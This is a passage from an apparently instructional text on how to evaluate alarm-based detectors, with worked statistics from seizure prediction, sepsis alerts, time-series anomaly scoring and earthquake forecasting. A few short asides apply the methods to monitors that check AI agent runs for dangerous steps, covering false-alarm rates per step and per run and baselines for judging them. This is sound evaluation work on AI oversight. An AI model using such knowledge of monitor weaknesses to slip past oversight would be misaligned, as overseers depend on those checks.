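Developers often don't know what an alarm will be used for, so Winterhalder and colleagues propose that they report the detection rate for a range of horizons, occurrence periods and false-alarm limits. They did so for an existing method, the dynamical similarity index, on 582 hours of recordings from 21 patients with 88 seizures. With a limit of 0.15 false alarms per hour and a horizon of 5 seconds, the method detected 10% to 20% of seizures when the occurrence period was a few minutes long, and about half when it was much longer. When the occurrence period exceeded 36 minutes,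 the detection rate rose no faster than that of random alarms, so the extra detections are no evidence of skill. A single figure for a 60-minute period would have hidden this. The detection rates themselves are probably too high, since the procedure tunes the method for sensitivity, apparently on the same recordings.

Researchers often use the data to choose the window. According to *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance*, many studies have searched a grid of lengths for the best occurrence period. *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network* compared results at different intervals and chose a 30-minute horizon and a 20-minute occurrence period "to achieve better predictive performance". The mean warning time was 48 minutes, close to the 50-minute maximum that these lengths allow, which suggests that the choice of window strongly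 influenced this result.

*Ngram-Derived Pattern Recognition for the Detection and Prediction of Epileptic Seizures* shows how much picking the most favourable settings can raise the reported prediction rate. With a 10-minute occurrence period, the method predicted 68% of seizures if the patient was assumed to need 10 minutes to act, 66% with 20 minutes and 47% with 30. Choosing the best of these three times case by case raised the rate to 75%. All these figures come from training on whichever seizure gave the best results. A real device would have to train on the first seizure it recorded, which gave rates of 47%, 50% and 31% for 10, 20 and 30 minutes.

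Searching for a window length does less harm if the search and the performance test use separate events. *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* selects each patient's occurrence period, between 10 and 55 minutes, using the first three seizures and measures performance on the later ones. This keeps the search from inflating the measured detection rate, although the chosen length may still not suit the patient.

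The specification should state the times in minutes, because the names alone are ambiguous. *Seamless integration for enhanced seizure prediction using HybridConvMobileNet on Typhoon HIL* defines the "seizure prediction horizon" as the period from 35 to 5 minutes before the seizure, when the alarm must occur, and the "seizure occurrence period" as the last five minutes. Winterhalder and colleagues use the two terms in nearly the opposite way, and would describe the same window as a 5-minute horizon followed by a 30-minute occurrence period.

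### Sepsis alerts under different windows

Ostermayer and colleagues studied the first version of Epic's sepsis model in 145,885 emergency department visits at two Houston hospitals. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, 2,253 (41%) had an alert at some point in their stay. Only 550 of them developed sepsis within six hours after the alert, the window Epic recommends. The published sensitivity for that window is 14.7%.

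Even the 14.7% depends on a debatable rule. It is 550 divided by 3,730, because the calculation counts the 1,703 septic patients whose alerts fell outside the window as patients without sepsis. If they count as misses, the detection rate is 550 out of 5,433, or 10.1%, so the same alerts can give a rate of 41%, 15% or 10%, depending on how those 1,703 patients are counted.

The median lead time was 0 minutes, and half of the alerts in septic patients came after onset. The exact split between alerts before and after onset is uncertain, because the paper also reports 1,126 alerts within the six hours before onset, which is hard to reconcile with 550. A doctor who hears that the model "caught 41% of sepsis cases" would not guess that it typically gave no advance notice.

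Precision changes with the window too. Wong and colleagues tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using the same threshold for every window within each system. With a 4-hour window, staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case, depending on the health system. With a 12-hour window the range was 21 to 35, and over the whole stay it was 4 to 8. The right window depends on how staff respond to the alert. Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole stay can suit a response such as adding the patient to a watchlist. An alert that calls a doctor to the bedside at once needs a shorter window.

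An alert can also come before the official onset and still be useless because doctors are already treating the patient. Dutta and colleagues report that Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of the model only on scores from before treatment began. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. One likely reason is that this version used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from doctors' decisions to treat.

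The updated model's performance declines less. When Wong and colleagues moved the onset to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test), the AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Median lead times fell from 1.9–10.3 hours to 1.4–7.1 hours. Dutta and colleagues found little or no decline when they kept only the scores from before the orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure based on precision rose at the same time, so this filter may also have changed the mix of patients. Anyone who scores alarms "before treatment" should therefore name the action that counts as treatment.

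### What one alarm earns when the event is long

A credit rule becomes harder to write when the event lasts a long time. In time-series anomaly detection, where programs look for unusual stretches in streams of measurements, a fault may cover hundreds of consecutive points. Researchers usually summarise performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is 1 for a perfect detector. Many of them first apply *point adjustment*, a procedure that *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) traces to Xu and colleagues:

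1. The detector flags individual points.
2. The scorer goes through the stretches that are known to be anomalous. If the detector flagged at least one point in a stretch, the scorer marks every point in that stretch as flagged.
3. Flags outside these stretches stay as they are.
4. The scorer calculates precision, recall and F1 from the altered flags.

Suppose a record has 100,000 points, including ten faults of 500 points each, and a detector flags 1% of points at random. The detector misses a fault only if it flags none of the fault's 500 points. The probability of that is 0.99^500, or 0.7%, so the expected adjusted recall is 99.3%. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function* (Gim and Min, 2023) gives the general formula, 1 − θ^*N*, where θ is the chance that a point goes unflagged and *N* is the number of points in the fault.

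The detector also flags about 950 normal points. After the adjustment, about 4,967 of the 5,000 faulty points count as found, so precision is 4,967 / (4,967 + 950), or 84%, and the F1 score is 0.91. Without the adjustment, recall would be 1%, precision 5% and the F1 score 0.02.

This happens on real benchmarks too. Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that point adjustment gives random scores a near-perfect F1, as Lyu (2026) recalls in *Did We Actually Fix It?*. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation*, random scores beat the leading methods on most of the benchmarks in that study, yet came last without the adjustment. Gim and Min ran a similar comparison with three neural networks. On data from the Mars Science Laboratory mission, random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.907 and beat two of the networks. The third, AnomalyTrans, reached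 0.943, but without the adjustment it scored 0.191, the same as random scores. On data from a water treatment plant, random scores reached only 0.453, below all three networks, so the inflation varies between datasets.

There is a serious argument for point adjustment. Gim and Min work at Kakao, an internet company that monitors its own services this way. They point out that an operator responds to the first alert, so flagging the other 499 points of a 500-point fault would add nothing. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), which still reports the adjusted score among others, gives the related reason that one fault in industry often affects many consecutive moments.

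This is a good reason to give full credit for one alarm, but it doesn't justify multiplying that credit by the length of the fault, as point adjustment does when it counts a hit as 500 correct points and a false alarm as one wrong point. If the scorer counted each fault once and each false alarm once, the random detector would have about 10 hits and 950 false alarms, for a precision of 1%.

Kim and colleagues introduced *PA%K*, one of several proposed repairs, which applies point adjustment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of the fault. As *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) explains, K = 0 is ordinary point adjustment, while K = 100 penalises even one missed point. Because an author could also choose K after seeing the results, both that paper and *Detecting the Undetectable* calculate the score at many values of K and report the area under the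 curve.

PA%K still gives little credit for one prompt alarm. Gim and Min give an invented example in which a detector flags a fault as soon as it begins and then raises no further alarms. It scores 0.93 with point adjustment but 0.22 with PA%K at K = 20. Another detector starts late but flags more of the fault, and it scores 0.93 under both rules. Gim and Min therefore propose reducing the credit with delay. An alarm *i* steps after the onset gets *d*^*i* of the full credit, so with *d* = 0.9 an alarm ten steps late gets 35%. The late detector's score then drops to 0.73, while the prompt one still scores 0.93.

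Evidence is mixed on whether these repairs stop random scores from winning. Lyu tested several replacement measures on six benchmarks. Under PA%K, a single run of random scores came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 2% of the data series, though some of the other measures fail when an author may report the best of many random runs. But in Gim and Min's comparison, random scores beat all three networks on two of the three data sets under PA%K at K = 20, and on two under the decay rule with *d* = 0.9. One of the latter two was the water treatment data, where two of the networks had been far better than random without any adjustment. A new scoring rule should therefore be tested on a detector with no skill before anyone relies on it.

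Results can't be compared when the credit rule is left unstated. Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series*, note that some papers use point adjustment and others ignore it, and that published results vary considerably because there is no common protocol. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, give an example where the same flags score 0.17 point by point and 0.95 after adjustment.

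### Silence after an alarm

A silence after each alarm prevents repeated alarms to the user when the score keeps crossing the threshold. A natural length for the silence is the horizon plus the occurrence period, because the first alarm already covers that time.

Silencing a detector after each alarm also makes a generous false-alarm limit easier to meet. Winterhalder and colleagues consider a limit of one false alarm per hour with half an hour of silence after each alarm. A detector that reaches this limit is silent half of the time, so its builder can make it far more sensitive without exceeding the limit. The detection rate of the dynamical similarity index approached 100% under such conditions. Alarms raised on a fixed hourly schedule, each covering the following 50 minutes, would "predict" 83% of seizures. Random alarms at the same rate would predict 57%, because some of them overlap.

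Muting a real detector after each alert can also make it miss events. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the updated Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. When they scored its predictions hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62. When they also muted the model for eight hours after each alert, it fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They think the score fell because patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay, and the muting then blocks alerts that would have come at the right time.

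The length of the silence therefore has to be the same in the test as in use. An event that begins while the detector is muted is a miss if no earlier alarm covers it. Wong and colleagues also simulated eight hours of silence, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but left precision low.

### The unit of counting

Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.62 when they counted hour by hour and 0.86 when they counted by patient, using the same model and the same hospitals. At a threshold of 25, precision was 14.5% by patient (about 6 false alerts for every true one) and 4% by prediction (about 24).

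The patient-level method takes one score from each stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest score of the whole stay. A false alarm two days before onset is not counted, because the analyst knows when the sepsis began and looks only at the last eight hours. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alarm, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

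The change of unit may not explain the whole gap. The hourly analysis began two hours after admission, so unlike the patient-level analysis, it left out cases in which sepsis began earlier. Wong and colleagues studied versions of the model that each hospital system had tuned on its own patients. They found a smaller difference, with values of 0.82–0.92 by hospital visit and 0.75–0.85 by prediction with a 12-hour window. Tuttle and colleagues don't claim that their method is always the right one. Counting by patient suits a measure taken once per patient, but if staff have to answer every alert, counting by prediction is a better fit.

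The unit also changes the false-alarm rate, since a small rate per step can become a large rate per run. Suppose a monitor checks an AI agent's run after every step and wrongly flags a harmless step with probability *q*. If the steps are independent, all *n* of them pass quietly with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one false alarm therefore has the same form as a random detector's chance of a hit:

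1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* = 5% and ten steps, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

| Steps in the run | 5% per step | 1% per step | 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

To keep false alarms to 1% of ten-step runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in a thousand.

Real steps are rarely independent. If a harmless run contains something that looks suspicious, the monitor may flag every step of that run and no steps in other runs. If all false alarms occurred this way, the rate per run would stay at 5%. The rate can also exceed 40%, up to a maximum of ten times 5%, or 50%, if no run has more than one false alarm.

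The Michigan data show that the formula can greatly overestimate false alarms. About 4% of the scores in patients who did not develop sepsis were above the threshold, and the median patient had 93 scores. If the scores had been independent, 98% of such patients would have had a false alarm. The actual share was 17%, which is what four or five independent scores per patient would produce. An evaluator should therefore count false alarms per run or per patient directly, and use the formula only as a warning about rates quoted per step.

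### The false-alarm budget

The last entry depends on what a false alarm does to the user. A false seizure warning frightens the patient, who may stop taking the warnings seriously after enough of them. If a false alarm triggers a drug or an electrical stimulus, that treatment can have side effects. Winterhalder and colleagues therefore want the limit to be based on clinical judgement about the particular device.

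They use the frequency of seizures as a guide. Patients under observation before surgery, whose doctors have reduced their medication, have up to 0.15 seizures per hour. At home, patients whose epilepsy resists drugs have about three a month, or 0.0042 per hour. If a device raises 0.15 false alarms per hour and catches every seizure, half of its alarms are false in hospital and 97% are false at home. Even with perfect detection and the opening example's limit of one false alarm a week, about 59% of alarms at home would be false.

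Once the false alarm budget is fixed, the developer sets the threshold to meet it and then measures the detection rate. Some evaluators fix the detection rate first. Wong and colleagues chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each hospital system and compared the false alarms, which is a fair way to compare hospitals. But the thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, and finding them required a good number of sepsis cases from each system. When events are rare, a threshold based on false alarms is easier to set accurately.

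Checking that a detector meets a strict false-alarm limit still takes time. Winterhalder and colleagues say that a limit of one false alarm a day requires at least 24 hours of seizure-free recording, with no more than one false alarm in it. This is a weak test, because a detector that averages two false alarms a day will pass it 41% of the time if they come at random. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a day takes three days without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one a week takes three weeks without one.

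## Testing whether the alarms beat chance

The random detector caught events by keeping a large part of the record under alarm. To judge a real detector, an analyst can calculate how many events its alarms would have caught by chance.

### The binomial test

Suppose the alarms cover a fraction *t* of the record, with overlapping time counted once. If *N* events fall at random, independently of the alarms and of each other, each one lands under an alarm with probability *t*. The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. The p-value for *h* hits is the chance of *h* or more:

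*p* = Σ C(*N*, *k*) × *t*^*k* × (1 − *t*)^(*N* − *k*), summed from *k* = *h* to *k* = *N*.

C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* events out of *N*. In *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, Zechar and Jordan (2008) recommend this distribution for testing a single set of alarms.

With the five-day window, the random detector's alarms covered 22% of the time (0.2212 before rounding), and there were ten breakdowns. The chance of exactly five hits is 0.03823, of six 0.00905, of seven 0.00147, and of eight or more 0.00017. These add up to the p-value of 0.049 given earlier for five hits. The p-value for seven hits is the sum of the last two terms, 0.0016.

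The formula gives p-values that are too small when events come in groups. If the ten breakdowns came in five pairs, a few hours apart, the alarms would usually catch both breakdowns in a pair or neither. Six hits would then mean three pairs out of five, which happens by luck 7.5% of the time, whereas the formula with *N* = 10 gives a p-value of 0.011.

### The Molchan diagram

The binomial test covers one threshold at a time. Seismologists show all the thresholds together on a *Molchan diagram*, which plots the miss rate (the share of events without an alarm) on the vertical axis against the alarm fraction *t* on the horizontal axis. A detector that never raises an alarm is at the top left, and one whose alarm is always on is at the bottom right. Alarms with no skill miss a share 1 − *t* of the events on average, so their expected position is on the diagonal between those corners.

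The random detector lies on the diagonal with both windows, at (0.22, 0.78) for the five-day window and (0.95, 0.05) for the 60-day window. A skilled detector traces a curve below the diagonal as its threshold is lowered.

The *probability gain* is the detection rate divided by the alarm fraction *t*. Five hits out of ten with *t* = 0.22 give a gain of 2.3, so breakdowns were 2.3 times as frequent during alarms as on average. The gain can't exceed 1/*t*, so alarms that cover 95% of the time have a gain of at most 1.05.

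When the alarm fraction is tiny, a single event can produce a very large gain. Mohammadigheymasi, Mousavi and Pombo (2026), in *ANADEF*, tested earthquake danger maps for Iran's Zagros mountains. At one extreme setting, the alarm covered about 8 of 18,000 map cells and contained one of 15 earthquakes, for a gain of about 152. If that earthquake had struck outside those cells, the gain would have been zero. The researchers therefore chose their thresholds using the detection rate minus the alarm fraction, which is the vertical distance below the diagonal.

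In *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) use the same difference to choose among hundreds of thousands of settings for a method of looking for electrical signals before earthquakes. They then test the best settings on data they had kept apart, as any such search requires.

Zechar and Jordan summarise the whole curve by the area above it, which they call the *area skill score*. It is 1 for a perfect detector and averages 0.5 for an unskilled one. Their later paper, *The Area Skill Score Statistic for Evaluating Earthquake Predictability Experiments* (2010), shows that with *N* events, unskilled alarms should get their *k*-th hit, on average, when they cover *k*/(*N* + 1) of the region. With ten events, the first hit comes at about 9% coverage and the fifth at about 45%.

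The score of an unskilled detector is therefore the average of *N* random numbers between 0 and 1, and it varies a lot when *N* is small. It exceeds 0.7 about 1.3% of the time with ten events and about 9% of the time with four, so a score of 0.7 from four events is weak evidence of skill.

### Places and times where events are common

Earthquakes are much more frequent in some places than in others, which can make a worthless alarm look excellent. If one tenth of a region's area has nine tenths of its earthquakes, a permanent alarm over that tenth catches about nine events out of ten. When the analyst measures the alarm fraction *t* by area, *t* is 0.1, the gain is 9, and the p-value for nine hits out of ten is about 1 in 100 million, even though anyone with a map of past earthquakes could have drawn the alarm.

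The remedy is to weight each place by its usual event rate. The active tenth then counts as 90% of the total, so the gain is 1 and the alarm sits on the diagonal. Molchan (2008) proves in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* that the diagonal represents random guessing only with these weights. He also suggests weighting places by population when the question is an alarm's social or economic cost. That is sensible for measuring that cost, but the diagonal then no longer represents random guessing.

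Skill is therefore always relative to a reference model. Zechar and Jordan's 2008 paper uses a smoothed map of past earthquakes as the reference in a ten-year experiment on Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. Neither pattern informatics, a pattern-recognition method, nor the official US hazard map is significantly better than this reference. *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* uses the same data and program but takes the hazard map as the reference, and pattern informatics is then significantly better over part of the diagram. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only the second would think much better of pattern informatics.

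In the Zagros study, Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues call beating a uniform random baseline "a minimal test". Alarms based only on a map of past earthquake rates covered 34% of the area, and 51 of the 55 later earthquakes fell inside them. The p-value against a uniform baseline is below one in a billion billion, even though the map only shows where earthquakes had been frequent before. The study's own method adds an estimate of stress in the rock and included the same number of earthquakes with alarms over 28% of the area, so the evidence for the stress estimate is the reduction from 34% to 28%.

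The same problem arises with time of day. If 80% of a patient's seizures come at night, a device that raises an alarm for eight hours every night covers a third of the time and catches about eight seizures out of ten. The binomial test gives a p-value of 0.003, even though the device uses only the time of day. Likewise, if most dangerous runs of an AI agent come from one kind of task, a monitor that flags every run of that kind will beat random alarms.

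### Moving the events or the alarms

Real records have gaps, rhythms and bursts that the binomial formula ignores. Analysts can allow for some of them by scrambling the timing of the events or the alarms many times and counting how often the scrambled records, called *surrogates*, have at least as many hits as the real one. The level of success expected by chance then depends on which features of the record the scrambling preserves.

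| Method | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Move each event separately | lengths and bursts of alarms | clusters and daily rhythm of events |
| Move each alarm separately | clusters and daily rhythm of events | bursts of alarms |
| Slide the whole alarm record by one random amount, wrapping the end round to the start | nearly all the spacing of both alarms and events | a daily rhythm they share, unless the slide is a whole number of days |

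Costa, Teixeira and Pinto (2024), in *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning*, trained a separate predictor for each of 40 patients on the first three seizures and tested it on that patient's remaining seizures, 104 across all patients. They then kept each patient's alarms fixed, moved the seizure onsets to random moments in the seizure-free time, and recalculated the detection rate, repeating this 30 times. One type of predictor beat chance in five patients and another did so in seven. At a 5% significance level, two of the 40 patients should pass by chance alone.

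Even those counts are probably too high. Costa and colleagues compared each patient's detection rate with the average of the 30 surrogates, apparently by a one-sample t-test. Suppose alarms with no skill cover 22% of the time and the patient has three test seizures. The alarms have a 53% chance of catching at least one. Catching one gives a detection rate of 33%, while the surrogates average about 22%, and with 30 surrogates the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. Adding surrogates makes the average more precise, so with enough of them any detection rate above the average becomes statistically significant, even for alarms with no skill.

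A valid test counts the surrogates that do at least as well as the real record. If *s* out of *n* do, the p-value is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 30 surrogates, the p-value can't fall below 0.03, so running a thousand is better.

Other researchers keep the events fixed and randomize the alarms. In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark describe a study by Shi, Liu and Zhang of the official Chinese earthquake predictions for 1990 to 1998. Shi and colleagues divided the country into 3,743 cells and drew random sets of alarmed cells to compare with the official ones. In one version every cell had the same chance of being drawn. In others the chance was proportional to the cell's past earthquake rate, which corrects for the fact that alarms in active places are more likely to succeed by chance.

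The Zagros study shows that a test's result can depend on how the map is scrambled. Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues tested whether the stress map added anything to past earthquake rates. Shuffling the map's cells one by one gave a p-value of 0.012. Sliding the whole map by random distances, which kept its smooth patches intact, gave 0.057. The second figure is more credible because a large patch can cover a group of earthquakes by luck more easily than scattered cells can. The researchers accept that the extra information is "not unambiguously established".

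### A trivial rule that looks highly significant

Luen and Stark have a more basic objection to tests that keep the alarms fixed and place the events at random. They illustrate it with the automatic rule mentioned earlier, which predicts that every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more will be followed by another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km.

Luen and Stark applied it to a global catalogue for 2000 to 2004, with 2,013 earthquakes of that size. Of these, 320 followed another within the alarm's distance and time, but many were aftershocks of larger earthquakes. They therefore counted an earthquake as predicted only if no larger one had struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days. That left 85 successful predictions, about 4% of the total (they round it to 5%). Since the alarms covered at most 0.036% of the space and time, the gain was over 100.

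The null model keeps the alarms and the place and size of every earthquake fixed, and shuffles the dates among the earthquakes. This common test accounts for some places being more active than others. In 1,000 shuffles, the highest number of successes was 48. The p-value for 85 is therefore below 0.001, though it would be naive to conclude from this that the rule is a breakthrough. The result also held in a smaller test on the 207 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in 2004, where seven successes gave a p-value of 0.041.

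Shuffling the dates breaks up the clusters that the rule exploits, so the alarms do better on the real catalogue than on the shuffled ones. The test also holds the alarms fixed, although the rule would have raised them on other dates if the earthquakes had come on other dates. In the shuffled catalogues, the alarms therefore still follow the original earthquake dates.

Clustering can produce very large gains. *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity* studies simulated earthquakes that can trigger others, and forecasts of them reach gains of several hundred when the alarms cover a small share of the time. A large gain over a null model without clusters is therefore not enough to support a claim for a new precursor.

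Some researchers try to avoid the problem by deleting aftershocks before the test. Luen and Stark reply that nobody can identify aftershocks with certainty and that results are known to change with the method of deletion. The usual method removes every smaller earthquake within a set time and distance of a larger one, which leaves the catalogue more evenly spaced than random events would be. They also think that comparing a method with random alarms is not enough. Random alarms ignore clustering as well, so the trivial rule would beat them too.

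The rule does predict better than chance, because an earthquake makes another one nearby more likely, and the test correctly detects this. But a small p-value doesn't show that the predictions work because of whatever the forecaster says he is measuring. A forecaster who says he uses electrical signals, but in practice raises more alarms after earthquakes, would pass the same test even if the signals were pure noise.

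### Comparing with a simple rule

As a remedy, Luen and Stark propose keeping the real events unchanged and running a simple automatic rule on them. They compare this to weather forecasting, where the rule "if it rains today, predict rain tomorrow" works fairly well, and a meteorologist who can't do better is of little use. For earthquakes, the analyst would adjust the rule until its alarms cover the same fraction of space and time as the detector's, then compare the detection rates. If the rule raises too many alarms, the analyst can toss a biased coin after each earthquake and raise an alarm only on heads.

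This comparison doesn't require a model of how earthquakes occur, because the real earthquakes are already clustered. It is also hard to misunderstand. The rule in the first section that flagged any response reaching the length limit served the same purpose for AI monitors, by showing that a high score could mean little.

A detector can still beat a simple rule by luck. Suppose the detector catches seven events out of ten and a rule with the same alarm fraction catches three. If both caught two of the same events, the detector alone caught five and the rule alone caught one. If the two were equally good, each of those six events would be equally likely to be caught by either, and the detector would catch at least five of the six 11% of the time. Seven hits with an alarm fraction of 22% had a p-value of 0.0016 against random alarms, so a record that is strong evidence that a detector beats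 chance can be only weak evidence that it beats a simple rule.

Total hits can also hide whether a method catches the most important events. A rule that waits for one event before predicting the next can never catch the first event of a cluster. Suppose ten break-ins occur in three clusters, and the rule catches the seven later ones while a detector catches only the three that come first. The rule has more hits, but most users would prefer the detector because nobody expects the first break-in. The analyst should therefore report first events separately.

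An author can also choose a weak rule after seeing the results. Luen and Stark let the rule's size threshold, duration and radius vary with the place or size of the first earthquake, which gives an author many versions to choose from. The author should fix the rule in advance and tune it as carefully as the detector, on the same training data.

### How little a few events can show

A report should give a confidence interval for the detection rate, because a p-value doesn't show how good a detector is. The interval is the range of true detection rates compatible with the observed hits. With few events, the safest choice is the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues also specify for their hit rates. For 8 hits out of 10, it runs from the true rate at which 8 or more hits would occur only 2.5% of the time to the true rate at which 8 or fewer would occur only 2.5%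 of the time.

| Hits | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate | Gain if alarms cover 22% | p-value against chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% | 0.9 to 4.5 | 0.036 |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% | 2.0 to 4.4 | 0.0002 |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% | 3.0 to 4.1 | below 1 in a billion |

The observed rates are almost the same, but 3 of 4 could come from almost any detector, from one no better than chance to an excellent one. Its p-value is below 0.05 even though its confidence interval includes 22%, the rate expected by chance, because the test is one-sided and puts the whole 5% at one end, while the interval leaves 2.5% at each end.

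These intervals assume independent events. If the 10 events were five linked pairs, and the 8 hits were four of those pairs, the interval would widen to 28% to 99%. A developer who tests a monitor on 50 dangerous runs made from five prompts may have evidence closer to that from five independent events than from 50.

### Better than chance, better than a simple rule, and useful

With enough events, even a tiny advantage over chance becomes statistically significant. A detector that catches 250 of 1,000 events with alarms covering 22% of the time has a p-value of about 0.02, but its gain is only 1.1, which is too small to be useful to most people.

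A large gain doesn't make a detector useful either. The seizure predictor in *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* caught 84 of 87 seizures while in warning about 14% of the time, a gain of 7. Luck can't explain that, although the reported threshold comes from the same results. But the predictor raised about five false alarms a day. At that rate, a patient at home with three seizures a month would get about 50 false alarms for every real one.

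A detector that performs no better than a simple rule may still be useful if the rule is useful. In that case the user might as well use the rule, which is easier to run and check.

In Molchan's analysis, the best policy is to raise an alarm whenever the current event rate exceeds *b*/*a*, where *a* is the cost of a missed event and *b* is the cost of a unit of time under alarm. Suppose a day of alarm costs a factory $10,000 and an unexpected breakdown costs $400,000 more than an expected one. Alarms then save money if breakdowns occur more often than once per 40 days of alarm. Since the usual rate is once in 100 days, the detector needs a gain above 2.5.

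Detecting five of the ten breakdowns gives a gain of 2.3, which is slightly too low to justify the detector's cost. Detecting seven gives a gain of 3.2, which would justify it. But the exact confidence interval for seven out of ten runs from 35% to 93%, so the true gain could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.2. Ten breakdowns are enough to show that this detector beats chance, but too few to show that it is worth its cost.

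## Correcting for the windows and thresholds that were tried

An author who tried several windows can still report a valid p-value if someone recorded what the search included. The simplest correction is a single multiplication. More demanding corrections repeat the whole search on scrambled data or set some of the events aside.

### Multiplying by the number of windows

The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows tried, *k*. The chance of getting at least one of several results is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the correction is valid however the windows overlap. Each p-value still has to be valid, and the correction does not account for clustered events or a poor null model.

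Suppose a detector catches seven of the ten breakdowns at the best of six lags. The p-value for that lag alone is 0.0016, and the correction raises it to about 0.01, which is still good evidence. If the detector caught only five, the correction would raise the p-value from 0.049 to 0.29.

The *Šidák correction*, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, is exact when the windows are independent. It gives 0.26 for five hits, as calculated earlier for the six lags, and about 0.01 for seven, where *p* is small enough that the two formulas nearly agree. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) advises using the correction only when independence can be justified.

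Correcting for the search also makes it harder for a good detector to reach significance. If the author fixes one lag in advance, five hits are enough for a p-value below 0.05. With six lags to choose from, six hits give a p-value of 0.06, so the detector needs seven. A detector with a true detection rate of 50% at the right lag gets five or more hits 62% of the time, but seven or more only 17%. Leaving out windows that the author has no real reason to try therefore improves a good detector's chance of reaching significance.

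Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false success, which is too strict for a team that screens many candidate signals and will test the best ones again. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false successes among the signals that pass. The analyst sorts the *N* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its position divided by *N*, and passes that signal and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values among 20 signals are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Four signals pass, but only the first would pass under Bonferroni. The limit holds for independent tests and some kinds of positively related ones.

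### Windows that overlap

Overlapping windows partly repeat the same test, so Bonferroni overcorrects for them. A detector with no skill has about a 5% chance of catching five or more breakdowns with a five-day window, and about the same chance of catching seven or more with a ten-day window. It has an 8.0% chance of doing at least one of these, compared with 9.7% if the two results were independent. Choudalakis expresses this as an *effective trials factor*, the number of independent tests that would give the same chance of a false success. Here it is about 1.6.

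With many windows, analysts can use the *maximum-statistic method*, which repeats the whole search on data from which they have removed any real connection. The IceCube Collaboration (2013), in *The IceCube Neutrino Observatory Part I*, describes a clear example. IceCube is a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The collaboration wanted to know whether 28 high-energy neutrinos had arrived around the times of 562 gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of radiation from space. Nobody knew how far apart the two should be, so the search used thousands of overlapping windows, from 10 seconds on either side of each burst to 15 days on either side. It works like this:

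1. Give the 28 neutrinos random arrival times within the periods when the detector was running, and leave the bursts as they are. Do this 100,000 times.
2. In every window, score how well the neutrinos match the bursts in time and direction. The scrambled scores show what chance produces in that window, so they can be used to convert any score into a p-value.
3. For each scrambled record, keep only the smallest p-value from all the windows.
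4. Find the smallest p-value in the real record in the same way.
5. Count the scrambled records whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the real one. Their share is the corrected p-value.

Suppose the smallest p-value in the real record were 0.001, and 4,000 of the 100,000 scrambled records had one at least as small. The corrected p-value would be 0.04. A Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.001 by several thousand, giving a corrected p-value of 1, the maximum.

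The method compares p-values because choosing by hit count would always select the widest window. The collaboration also kept the real arrival times hidden while it prepared the analysis, so nobody could adjust the search to fit them.

To apply the method to a detector, an analyst can slide the alarm record by a random amount, as in the single-window tests, and then try every lag, width and threshold that the author tried. The scrambling must remove the connection between alarms and events and change nothing else. The analyst also has to repeat every step that used the data. If the author tuned the threshold on the ten breakdowns, the analyst has to retune it on each scrambled record. Grosso and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model fitted to the same data has to be retrained each time, which can take a lot of computation.

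The number of repetitions needed depends on how strong a claim the author wants to make. Particle physicists usually require *five sigma*, a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. Bayer and Seljak note in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* (2020) that testing at this level by simulation takes more than about 10 million repetitions. A few thousand are enough to check a p-value of 0.01.

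### Deciding what counts as "elsewhere"

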